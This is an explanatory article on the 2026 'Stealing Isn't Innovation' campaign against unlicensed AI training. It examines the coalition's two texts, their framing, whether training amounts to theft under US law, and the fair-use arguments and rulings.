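# The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" Statement: Its Arguments on Theft, AI Slop and American Competitiveness

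## What does the statement say, and who is speaking?

"Stealing Isn't Innovation" is a public campaign against the unlicensed use of creative work to build generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, trade associations and other groups from the creative industries, launched it in the United States on 22 January 2026 with a short statement. About 800 actors, musicians, writers and other artists had signed the statement, which describes this unlicensed use as theft. AI companies reply that American copyright law already permits it, and that requiring a license for every work would help China.

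The coalition issued two texts, which much of the press coverage treated as one. The signed statement is eight sentences long and carries the artists' names. The launch release is a longer press release that the coalition wrote and the artists did not sign. Only the launch release makes claims about misinformation, deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video that pass for a real person), low-quality "AI slop" and the loss of America's lead in AI.

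### The coalition and the launch

The Human Artistry Campaign began in March 2023. Its founding announcement, RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), lists more than 40 members. They include the record companies' trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA); the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the Authors Guild; the union federation AFL-CIO; and the players' associations of three professional sports leagues. Within weeks the coalition had more than 70 members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As AI booms, campaign defending ‘irreplaceable role of human artistry’*. By the time "Stealing Isn't Innovation" launched in 2026, it had more than 180 around the world.

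Music Business Worldwide's *Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and other artists join AI licensing campaign* credits the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association with forming the coalition. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) likewise traces it to the US record industry, with backing from the wider media and entertainment sectors. This origin affects how to read "our" in the statement's central line, "Stealing our work is not innovation", because many recording artists have transferred the copyright in their recordings to a label. Complete Music Update observes that labels and artists agree that AI companies must pay, but that their interests can diverge once the money arrives. Groups of musicians have already criticised the major labels for a lack of transparency about their deals with the AI song-generation companies Udio and Suno, a dispute the campaign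 does not mention.

On launch day, creators posted an image of static on their social media accounts, and the Authors Guild told its members to expect the same message in newspapers and at bus stations. Moiya McTier, the coalition's senior advisor, said the static stands for a future "bland and devoid of human creativity". Another campaign graphic shows the slogan in black over handwritten signatures, with the A and the I of "INNOVATION" in blue.

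IP CloseUp's *Celeb and Other Creators Denounce A.I. Theft* (2026) reports that the advertisements began on the front page of the *New York Times* and continued at intervals. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, also announced that the paper supported the campaign "to fight the systematic theft of our work by A.I. companies", and the *Times* is in litigation with OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity over AI. IP CloseUp, which is friendly to the campaign, could not establish how much of the cost the *Times* had paid.

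The best-known signatories include the actors Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musicians Cyndi Lauper, Bonnie Raitt and Questlove, the members of R.E.M., and the novelists Jodi Picoult, George Saunders and Jonathan Franzen. A few signatories had fought AI companies before. Johansson threatened OpenAI with legal action in 2024 over a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers. Andrea Bartz was the lead plaintiff in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

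The number of signatories varies with the date and with whether organisations are counted. On launch day, PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) gave more than 700, while TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* reported a rise from 700 to over 800 during the day. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) gave nearly 800 individual creators. Four weeks later, Luke Hogg and Nick Garcia, critics of the campaign, wrote of nearly 1,000 artists. The highest figure, over 1,000, comes from an opinion piece supporting the campaign, IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026), and includes organisations as well as people. About 800 is therefore the safest figure for individuals at the launch.

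### What developers do with the works, and what copyright covers

To train a text model, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of writing. Much of it comes from scraping, in which a program visits web pages, copies their contents and follows their links to more pages. Developers also buy access to archives, and some have downloaded books from pirate libraries. They split the text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and have the model predict each piece from the ones before it. The first predictions are close to random. After each batch, a procedure compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (many billions in a large model) to make the correct pieces a little more probable. After trillions of pieces, the model can write. Many image models instead learn to remove random noise that the developer has added to pictures.

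The finished model is a very large set of numbers and contains no library of the works in the ordinary sense. But a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out that models can sometimes reproduce portions of their training data. OpenAI once argued that training AI without copyrighted material would be "impossible" because copyright now covers virtually every kind of human expression.

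That is only a mild exaggeration. Copyright attaches automatically to original expression as soon as someone writes it down or records it, so it covers blog posts and holiday photographs as well as films and novels. It does not cover facts, ideas or a general style. The owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute the work, and to perform or display it in public. Training mainly involves the right to copy, because developers copy works when they collect them and again when they prepare them for the model.

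Whether those copies need permission depends mainly on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without consent. A court weighs four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. The second is the nature of the work, with a novel getting more protection than a table of facts. The third is how much the copier took, and the fourth is the effect on the work's market or value. No single factor decides every case. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives no general answer for AI training. In a passage that the law firm Mintz (2025) quotes, the Office says the outcome depends on "what works were used, from what source, for what purpose", and on how the developer controls what the model produces.

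A licence removes the question because the owner agrees to the use on set terms, usually for payment. Two days before the campaign began, for instance, Udio signed an agreement with Merlin, a licensing group for independent labels. Udio may train on music from Merlin members who choose to take part, and pays them for it. Under an opt-out, the developer may use a work until its owner objects. The nearest thing on the web today is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. Visitors can ignore the request, and making it can harm the site. A submission to a U.S. Senate hearing in 2025 cited publishers' complaint that they could not keep their pages out of Google's AI training without losing their place in its search results.

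### The signed statement, sentence by sentence

IP CloseUp reprints the full signed statement, which is about 130 words long. The same wording appears in C4SIF's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” Anti-AI Copyright Propaganda Ad Campaign* (2026), a hostile blog post whose author came across the text in the *Times*'s daily news email.

The statement's first sentence calls America's creative community "the envy of the world" and credits it with producing jobs, economic growth and exports. The signers, most of whom make art for a living, do not mention what art is worth to readers, viewers or listeners.

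In the second sentence, they accuse some of the biggest technology companies, "many backed by private equity and other funders", of building AI platforms from American creators' work "without authorization or regard for copyright law" instead of protecting "this valuable asset". A company that relies on fair use would admit that it did not ask permission but deny that it disregarded copyright law, since fair use is part of that law.

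In the third, fourth and fifth sentences, which contain the slogan, artists, writers and other creators jointly declare that stealing their work is neither innovation nor progress: "It's theft – plain and simple." Hogg and Garcia object that the signers never specify whether the theft is the scraping, the training or the finished model's output.

The last three sentences present licensing deals and partnerships as the remedy. The signers say some AI companies have already taken this "responsible, ethical route", and that "it is possible to have it all", meaning advanced, fast-developing AI and respect for creators' rights.

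The statement makes no demand of Congress and does not mention China. It also does not ask for a right to opt out, payment for past training, or the withdrawal of existing models. Its demand is moderate, and much milder than the word "theft" might suggest.

PetaPixel and Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* both quote a third, still shorter text. It begins "Big Tech is trying to change the law so they can keep stealing" and calls this un-American and "theft on a grand scale". It closes with an invitation to join and the words "The following creators all agree", which suggests that it stood directly above the list of names. If so, the artists also put their names to an accusation about lobbying. They still did not sign the claims about slop or model collapse, but Engadget quotes from all three texts within a few paragraphs, so its readers could easily think they did.

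### What the launch release adds

*“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union, reprints the launch release at length. The coalition begins with the same accusation in stronger language, saying that "profit-hungry" companies have carried out a "massive rip-off". It then lists consequences that the signed statement does not mention.

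Some of these concern the creative industries. The coalition says the copying threatens America's "soft power", its ability to influence other countries through the appeal of its culture. It also says the copying destroys the incentive to make new work, because AI products compete directly with the originals and creators will soon be unable to afford to continue. In the most sweeping passage, the coalition predicts a world with "no news, no art, no films, no music, no videos", where everything is machine-made and alike.

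The coalition also warns of harms to everyone. It says the "illegal intellectual property grab" fosters an information ecosystem full of misinformation, deepfakes and slop. This, it argues, risks model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy because developers repeatedly train them on earlier models' output, and so threatens American superiority in AI. The coalition says the same result would follow if creators lose their income, because AI needs a constant supply of new human work. Creators would produce less, and future models would have little to train on except slop and synthetic data, which is training material that other models have generated.

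The coalition also accuses the companies of bad faith, arguing that the licences they have signed with some rightsholders show that they "know the law and recognize the market". That inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company may pay for certainty, better-organised files or material it cannot reach on the open web, and still believe it has no duty to pay for the rest.

As remedies, the coalition asks for licensing, enforcement and a right for creators "to opt out of GenAI training altogether". The opt-out seems redundant alongside the demand for consent, because if every use needs a licence, artists can keep their work out of training by refusing to grant one. It does make sense as protection for artists whose work someone else can license, such as a musician whose label has signed a deal with an AI company. The coalition does not say whether this is what it means.

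It is also unclear whether the campaign covers deepfakes. Hypebot's *Musicians ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign Launches* notes that the coalition is a leading supporter of the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give each person a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. But in March the campaign's defender on IPWatchdog expressed surprise that critics had brought up the bill, since the campaign "focused on AI training, not deepfake abuses". That is true of the signed statement, though the coalition's launch release listed deepfakes among the results of unlicensed training.

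Others had already appealed to national strength. The Copyright Alliance, another supporter of "Stealing Isn't Innovation", had run a campaign with the slogan "Strong IP Strong AI Strong US". *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, an open letter from film and television workers to the US government about its plans for AI, also cited jobs and soft power.

### How the two texts frame the dispute

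Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article in the *Journal of Communication*. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. One sentence may promote several of these, and a text need not promote all four, though both texts here do.

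| Function of the frame | Signed statement | Launch release |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI companies use American creators' work without permission | The copying also threatens soft power, reliable information and the quality of future AI |
| Cause | Some of the biggest technology companies and their funders | "Fierce competition for leadership" among "profit-hungry" companies |
| Moral judgement | "Theft – plain and simple" | An "illegal intellectual property grab" by companies that know better |
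| Remedy | Licensing deals and partnerships | Licensing, enforcement and a right to opt out |

As the table shows, the coalition's launch release blames the copying on the race for leadership in AI, yet recommends licensing as the way for America to stay ahead in that race.

Four phrases in the signed statement do much of the framing. One is "American creators", which makes scraping sound like a national issue, although scraping programs collect work from everywhere, the coalition has members in many countries, and Blanchett, one of the most prominent signers, is Australian. The phrase suits an audience in Washington, for whom harm to Americans is a stronger reason to act than harm to artists in general.

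"Private equity" refers to investment firms that buy stakes in companies outside the stock market. Many Americans associate such firms with debt and job cuts, so the phrase makes the dispute sound like one between working artists and financiers. With "and other funders" added, the description is loose enough to fit almost any company that has raised money. The coalition also has large corporate interests, including the three major record companies.

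The statement calls the creative community a "valuable asset," which presents a group of people as something the nation owns and ought to guard. But the companies allegedly stole individual works, which belong to individual owners. Shifting from the works to the community makes a private claim for payment seem as urgent as a public loss.

The signers write that "it is possible to have it all," anticipating the objection that licensing would slow AI down. As evidence, they cite deals that some companies have signed. These deals show that developers can license some material, but not whether they could license enough of it, at a price they could afford, to train a leading model.

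Entman also held that what a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Neither the signed statement nor Allegro's copy of the launch release contains the words "fair use", the companies' main defence.

### The fear of an exemption

A notice sent out to recruit signatories, reproduced in script.ie's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026), is blunter about the purpose. It warns that "some in Congress" are considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright, so that companies could copy artists' work and generate competing art without permission or payment. The notice names no bill or member of Congress, but such proposals did exist in public debate. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press had urged Congress to write a fair-use exemption for AI training into law, and to soften it with an official opt-out system modelled on robots.txt.

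At present, a company that trains on unlicensed work has to defend itself under the four fair use factors and may lose, which gives it a reason to pay. A statutory exemption would remove that risk, and with it much of the artists' bargaining power. The fourth of the coalition's seven founding principles is that governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI developers. The word "new" implies that current law does not already excuse the copying, which the companies dispute.

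The organisers took their model from Britain. The notice credits more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, with helping to defeat a similar move there, and calls for the same in the United States. *Sony Music Group Joins Industry Push for Ethical AI*, the record company's message of support, names the British "Make It Fair" campaign as the inspiration and addresses Congress as well as AI companies.

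### The argument in six premises

Taken together, the two texts yield an argument that neither sets out in order:

1. Copying creative work to train AI without the owner's consent is theft.
2. This copying endangers the creative industries, which are a national asset.
3. It also feeds misinformation, deepfakes and AI slop.
4. Slop, together with a shrinking supply of new human work, degrades the models that developers train later.
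5. Degraded models would cost the United States its lead in AI.
6. Licensing prevents all of this and still allows AI to advance quickly.

The conclusion is that AI companies should license what they use, and that Congress should not excuse them from doing so.

The artists signed the first premise, most of the second and the second half of the sixth. Only the coalition makes the third, fourth and fifth, and the fourth depends on the third and the fifth on the fourth. The third is the least developed. The coalition writes only that licensing and enforcement "help to thwart these challenges" and doesn't explain how, though a company could license every work in its training data and still sell a model that produces slop or deepfakes.

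The first premise does not depend on the others. If unlicensed training is theft, artists have a complaint whether or not it harms exports or future models. If it is lawful, the other premises could still give Congress a reason to change the law, but artists would then be asking for a new protection. The statement instead presents them as owners whose existing rights the companies have ignored.

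## Is training on unlicensed work theft?

The signers' use of "theft" is normal in everyday English. People talk about stealing a joke or an idea even though its author still has it. But the signers' description of the matter as "plain and simple" is much harder to defend, because it suggests that training a model on a novel is as clear a case of theft as taking someone's car.

### What copying takes

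Critics of the word "theft" have a point when they object that copying doesn't deprive owners of their work. Much of what makes theft wrong is that the owner loses the thing stolen, such as a bicycle. A photographer whose photograph is copied still has it and can go on printing and selling it.

The point has limits, because American law already applies "theft" to some takings that leave the owner in possession. Many states punish theft of services, such as leaving a hotel without paying. A federal statute on the theft of trade secrets covers people who photograph or download a confidential document and leave the original in place. The victims still lose something definite, since the hotel loses its fee and the company loses the secrecy that made the information valuable.

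An artist whose work is used for training without permission can lose control over its use, a licence fee or customers. The loss of control is certain, because the company gave the artist no chance to refuse. The loss of a fee is harder to establish. Calling the fee stolen assumes that the law requires a licence for training, which the companies deny, and even if it does, a company might have left the work out rather than pay for it. Losing customers may do the most damage, as when an illustrator's clients switch to an image generator. But a rival illustrator could win the same clients without stealing anything, so the loss of customers does not by itself show theft.

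In 2012, the criminal law scholar Stuart Green wrote in the *New York Times* that lay people draw a sharp moral distinction between file sharing and genuine theft, even when the property has the same value. He cited several studies, including one he had run with the psychologist Matthew Kugler. That research concerned individuals who download songs or films for themselves. People may well judge a company that copies millions of books for profit more harshly.

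### Copying and theft in American law

The leading case, the Supreme Court's *Dowling v. United States* (1985), concerns bootleg Elvis Presley records. In the late 1970s, a collector named Paul Dowling and a partner began pressing records of unreleased Presley performances. They never paid the owners of the songs, and Dowling was soon mailing several hundred packages a week. Prosecutors charged him with copyright infringement and with shipping stolen goods across state lines. The RIAA, which decades later helped form the Human Artistry Campaign, filed a brief supporting the government. The justices voted six to three to throw out his convictions for shipping stolen goods. He had not appealed his convictions for infringement.

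Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, read the stolen-goods statute as requiring that someone physically take the goods before they cross a state line. An infringer takes no goods in this way and does not "wholly deprive its owner of its use". Blackmun added that copyright is a limited kind of property because the law lets other people make fair use of a work. He concluded that infringement "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud".

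He also considered the consequences of the government's theory. The Court had recently rejected a fair use defence from *The Nation*, a political magazine, and held that it infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. Government lawyers conceded that, on their theory, prosecutors could have charged the magazine with transporting stolen goods if the copies were valuable enough. AI companies also rely on a fair use defence that may fail. Calling infringement theft whenever that defence fails would treat a publisher who misjudges the law like a bootlegger who knows he has no right to copy.

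Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, saw no reason to treat intangible property differently. He argued that the rights to publish, copy and distribute are nearly everything a copyright owner has, so someone who takes them over for profit commits theft. The majority decided only what one criminal statute covers, following the usual rule that courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly. Blackmun accepted that people may "colloquially" link infringement with wrongful appropriation. *Dowling* therefore restricts what prosecutors may charge but leaves artists free to use the word "theft" more loosely.

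Congress later put the word "theft" in the title of a copyright statute. In 1994 prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with conspiring to commit wire fraud for running an online bulletin board where users exchanged commercial software for free. He made no money from it, so the criminal copyright law of the time did not reach him. The judge applied *Dowling* in his *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* and dismissed the charge. Congress closed the gap with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which made it a crime to wilfully copy or distribute works with a total retail value above $1,000 within 180 days, even without seeking a profit. In the operative provisions, Congress kept the word "infringes" and the requirement of wilfulness, which would make it hard to convict a company that honestly believed its training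 was fair use.

The artists' best quotation comes from Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. Breyer wrote that deliberate unlawful copying is "no less an unlawful taking of property than garden-variety ...". Two justices from the *Dowling* majority, John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined his opinion. But Breyer made the comparison as a concession while arguing against stricter liability for technology companies whose products customers can use to infringe. He immediately added that such "highly general principles" could not settle how to balance the competing interests. His comparison also covers only unlawful copying, so it does not apply to training if training is fair use.

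Judges have also had to decide whether the word "theft" is fair to a defendant. In 2013, the file-hosting service Hotfile was facing trial against film studios and asked Judge Kathleen Williams to keep words such as "piracy", "theft" and "stealing" away from the jury. The studios objected that these are common words for infringement, according to TorrentFreak's *Hotfile Wants MPAA to Stop Using Piracy, Theft and Stealing Terms*. Williams granted the request in part, ordering that the parties "may not use pejorative terms but may use terms of art", as quoted in Infowarrior's *MPAA Banned From Using Piracy and Theft Terms in Hotfile Trial*. She did not elaborate, according to ABA Journal's *Are website founders 'pirates' and 'thieves'?*. "Theft" is an unlikely term of art in a copyright case, though "piracy" might have qualified. Hotfile settled for $80 million before the order could be tested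 at trial.

Williams restricted the studios' language even though she had already held Hotfile liable for its users' infringement. In a Texas criminal case in 2010, however, a federal judge refused to exclude the phrase "music piracy". *Why Did Congress Write the Copyright Act's Criminal Provisions* (2010), written by a lawyer, laments that decision. These rulings concern what might prejudice a jury. They are evidence that "theft" is a loaded word, but they don't settle whether it is false.

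### Which act is the theft?

In *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, Hogg and Garcia (2026) ask, "What, exactly, is the theft?" Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation and Garcia at Public Knowledge, two policy organisations. They distinguish between obtaining works, training on them and generating outputs, which each raise different questions. Obtaining works raises questions of consent and access controls. For training, the questions are whether it is fair use and whether the model replaces the originals in the market. For outputs, they are how often models reproduce protected material and how to stop that without banning legitimate tools.

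People who use the slogan seem to have different acts in mind. The signers object to companies "using American creators' work to build AI platforms", which sounds like training. The Authors Guild likewise describes the campaign as a demand that AI systems not train on unlicensed work. But in its launch release, quoted by IPWatchdog, the coalition protests against "illegal mass harvesting", which sounds more like obtaining the work. Erin Madeley, the head of Australia's media union, has used almost the same slogan to object to something else. In Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026), she accuses technology companies of "taking others' work and selling it as their own" and speaks of the "theft of people's voices". Her complaint is closer to plagiarism and impersonation, which concern AI outputs.

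The Copyright Alliance replied to Hogg and Garcia on IPWatchdog in March 2026, calling the slogan "simple and obvious, and difficult to contest". It said the public had correctly understood the campaign as support for the principle that "willing buyers and sellers" should license AI training. This makes clear that the campaign is mainly about training, but it does not explain why unlicensed training is theft, since someone can believe that companies should pay for training without believing that they stole anything.

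#### Obtaining the works

The word "theft" fits best when a company downloads books from a pirate library. The company knows the books are for sale and takes copies without paying, so each author loses a definite sum, the price of one copy. The harm can be worse if the company uses BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually also pass pieces of it to others. In testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, Smith (2025) argued that this sharing speeds up everyone else's downloads and so makes piracy more attractive than buying. He added that companies have less reason to license works they can take from pirate networks.

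The government made a related argument in *Dowling*. It said the records should also count as stolen because there was evidence that the bootleggers had obtained some source tapes illicitly. The Supreme Court declined to consider this, partly because the indictment rested only on the lack of permission from the songs' owners. *Dowling* therefore does not settle whether a copy made from a stolen original can itself be stolen goods.

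"Theft" fits the scraping of public web pages much less well than the copying of pirated books. A company that copies a free page might break the site's terms or ignore its robots.txt file, but it has not avoided a price that other readers pay. Copying articles from behind a paywall is closer to copying pirated books, because other readers pay for access.

In September 2026 Keith Kupferschmid (2026), chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, began a four-part series on pirated sources with *AI’s Piracy Problem*, subtitled "You Can't Build an Empire on Stolen Goods". The second part, *Fair Use Is Not a Shield AI Companies Can Use*, discusses the first fair use factor. The last, *You Can’t Steal Your Way to Fair Use*, discusses "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse help to someone who behaved wrongfully in the matter at issue. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed an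 amicus brief (advice to a court from an outside party) in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. In one section, it argued that the knowing use of pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

This accusation is more precise than the slogan and easier to defend, but the Copyright Alliance still makes the broader one. It also argues in the brief that training has no transformative purpose, and in the title of its press release it asks the court to stop "Generative AI's Stealing of Creative Works".

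Acquiring books without paying for them best fits the word "theft", but a company can remedy that cheaply by buying copies. Half a million books at $20 each would cost $10 million, and each author would earn the royalty on a single sale. That is much less than artists are asking for, because they want payment for training. Hogg and Garcia observe that how someone got a book and whether they learned from it are separate questions, and that a federal judge separated them in the authors' case against Anthropic.

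#### Training on them

The copies made during training stay inside the company, and the owners can still sell their works. Defenders of training say the developer extracts only what copyright doesn't protect, such as facts and patterns of language. Public Knowledge's *Piracy vs. Fair Use* compares training with *Sony v. Connectix*, in which a court allowed a company to copy protected code while building software that did not itself infringe.

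Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025), a copyright lawyer, thinks such comparisons fail. She argues that the copier in the earlier technology cases was not trying to capitalise on authors' expression, whereas AI developers use expressive works to produce more expressive works. This seems right about at least some training data, since a good novel is valuable to a developer partly because it is well written. But it is an argument about fair use, and whether it succeeds is a legal question that Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who testified at the same hearing as Smith, called "novel". That makes it hard to call training theft "plain and simple".

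#### Producing outputs

If a model reproduces pages of a novel almost word for word, its developer may have infringed copyright in the ordinary way. Calling that theft is no stranger than calling a bootleg record stolen. Charlesworth argues that models are prone to generating infringing copies. She also points to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for online material and copies it to answer a user's question.

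Most outputs do not closely resemble any one work. A singer may lose a commission to a machine-made song in their general style, but copyright does not cover style, and people have always been free to imitate it. Artists may resent this imitation more than anything else the companies do, but the accusation of theft has the least legal support here.

Still, Hogg and Garcia separate their three acts too neatly. Stout (2026), in the *George Mason Law Review*, distinguishes infringement in training from infringement in outputs but calls them "not strictly separable", because a model's outputs can affect the market for the originals, which bears on whether the training was fair use. An artist therefore has some reason to object to the whole process, from copying to competing product.

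### Labour and free riding

AI companies could be wronging artists even if "theft" is the wrong word. The most familiar argument is that artists spend years acquiring a skill, and companies profit from the results without paying. Moiya McTier makes this argument in the launch release, reprinted by Local 802 AFM as *Stealing Isn't Innovation*, where she accuses AI companies of earning billions by exploiting artists' "practiced craft". The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, adds that innovation creates new value, while AI "takes existing value from creators".

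If labour alone earned a right to payment, people would also owe money for building on someone else's recipe, theorem or comic style, which they now do without paying. The judge in LaMacchia's case quoted the Supreme Court's view that the primary objective of American copyright is to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", not to reward labour. An artist may answer that the law has its priorities wrong, but then needs to explain why labour earns a right over training in particular. The appeal to labour also leaves open how much artists should be paid. A single novel makes very little difference to a model trained on trillions of words, so a payment in proportion to the novel's contribution might be tiny.

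The complaint about free riding is narrower and better. Benefiting from other people's efforts is often harmless, as when a restaurant gains customers from the theatre next door. It looks unfair when the free rider uses the benefit to compete with the people whose efforts produced it. A company that trains an image generator on illustrators' pictures and then sells it to the illustrators' clients fits that description closely. The argument is weaker for works that the generator's output is unlikely to replace. It also supports a demand for fair competition, and copyright may not be the best way to meet that demand. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, warns that stretching copyright to deal with generative AI could stifle innovation and still fail to protect creators.

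### Is training like reading?

AI companies and their defenders reply that people learn from copyrighted works too. A novelist reads hundreds of novels, picks up techniques from them and writes competing books. The novelist owes those authors nothing beyond the price of the books, and not even that for books from a library. The companies argue that if such learning is not theft when a person does it, training a model should not count as theft either.

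The analogy to human learning is a good argument against the idea that authors deserve payment whenever someone profits from having learned from them, since nobody applies that rule to people. But a reader can learn from a book without copying it, while a developer has to make copies. Scale also matters. Someone who learns to write might produce a few dozen books in a lifetime, while a company that trains a model can sell writing to millions of customers at once. Readers' freedom to profit from what they learn without paying the author developed at a time when no reader could do that.

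Federal judges have disagreed about whether training AI is comparable to teaching people to write. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup compared authors' complaint about competition from AI to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the analogy because teaching children does not let one person generate countless competing works.

The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* argues that if AI companies may download any work because their models merely learn from it, everyone else should be free to do the same. A student who downloaded a pirated textbook could say it was only for learning. This argument is hard for companies that used pirate libraries to answer, but it has less force against a company that bought its books, because a student may also buy a textbook and learn everything in it.

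### When AI companies complain of copying

AI companies have themselves complained about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American labs had developed. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

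When OpenAI complains that DeepSeek is free riding, it makes the same argument as the artists, that another company took the product of expensive work without permission and used it to build a competitor. If learning from other people's work is acceptable as long as the learner makes something new, DeepSeek can use that defense too. Copyright also gives the American companies little help, because US law protects only works with a human author, and text that a model writes on its own has none.

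An AI company can consistently hold that anyone may learn from material they obtained honestly, and still object to broken agreements and fake accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and customers accept those terms when they open an account. Using false identities to get around restrictions is also deceptive.

But a company that takes this position has to apply it to its own conduct, so it cannot defend downloading from pirate libraries. It would also have trouble defending a scraper that disguised itself to get past a website's restrictions or violated terms the company had accepted. Scraping an open page is easier to defend if nobody asked the company to accept the page's terms.

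If the artists consider all unlicensed training on other people's work theft, and OpenAI's account of DeepSeek's training is accurate, then they must also accept that DeepSeek stole from OpenAI, even though OpenAI built its models partly from the artists' work.

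## What is the fair-use answer, and what have courts decided?

AI companies answer the accusation of theft by arguing that training is fair use, which would mean they need no licence and infringe nobody's rights. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, one of them reluctantly. In September 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. The largest case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still before a judge in New York.

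### The companies' case

AI companies say they copy books so that software can measure, across millions of texts, things nobody owns, such as English grammar or the habit of ending a chapter on a cliffhanger. No customer receives the copies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supports OpenAI in the New York case, calls training "among the most clearly transformative uses" a court has had to evaluate. In an excerpt published in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the association says developers analyse the works and do not copy them "to be consumed or distributed".

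The companies have good precedents. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, places training in a line of cases about technologies that have to copy works to analyse them. In one, a games company copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In another, a plagiarism-detection service kept students' essays to compare with new ones. The Authors Guild lost the best-known case in 2015, over Google's scanning of millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. All three defendants won on fair use. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, concludes from these cases that technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market.

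This principle also helps the companies answer the facts that look worst for them. The companies copy whole books, but so did Google, which needed the full text to make each book fully searchable. They do it for profit, but courts give that less weight when the purpose is very different from the author's. And if a model's output contains none of a novelist's expression, any sales she loses to it result from lawful competition.

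### The right holders' case

Right holders reply that Google's copies helped readers find books, whereas a language model produces text that people may read instead of those books. Their best precedent is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that this licensing was not transformative, because both the photograph and the portrait served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the earlier decisions the companies rely on. If a developer trains a model on songs so that customers can make songs, its purpose looks much like that of the original songs.

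They also say the companies are refusing to pay for something others buy. The Copyright Alliance points to OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and to Amazon's with the *New York Times*. Such deals matter because courts sometimes count lost licence fees as market harm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court that covers New York ruled against an oil company whose researcher had photocopied whole journal articles. One reason was that a clearing house already sold photocopying licences.

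The companies call this reasoning circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law requires one. The *Texaco* court recognized the problem and counted only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". That test is hard to apply to AI training because licensing deals have multiplied while the lawsuits are pending.

### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office weighed these arguments in its May 2025 report, a few weeks before the California rulings. Its views can influence judges but do not bind them. The Office described a spectrum of uses. Near one end, a company trains a model on books and articles to moderate online content, a purpose very different from that of the original works. At the other end, a company trains a model to produce close substitutes for the works it copied. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied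 dataset would "often be transformative".

The Office rejected two of the companies' favourite arguments. To the claim that training uses only unprotected information, it replied that language models learn how authors choose and arrange words, which is the essence of written expression. It also thought the analogy with human learning was weak, partly because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read.

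The Office's most controversial argument is about market dilution. Copyright cases usually ask whether a copy replaces a sale of the original, as when someone watches a pirated film instead of buying a ticket. Under the dilution theory, a model could harm the market for romance novels by filling it with cheap machine-made ones, even if none of them copies a particular book. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but argued that the fourth factor, the effect on a work's "potential market" or value, is broad enough to cover it. It concluded that companies exceed the established limits of fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to make expressive content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained them illegally.

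The White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report appeared, and she challenged the dismissal in court. The report is therefore little evidence of the administration's own view, though the dismissal does not affect the quality of the report's reasoning.

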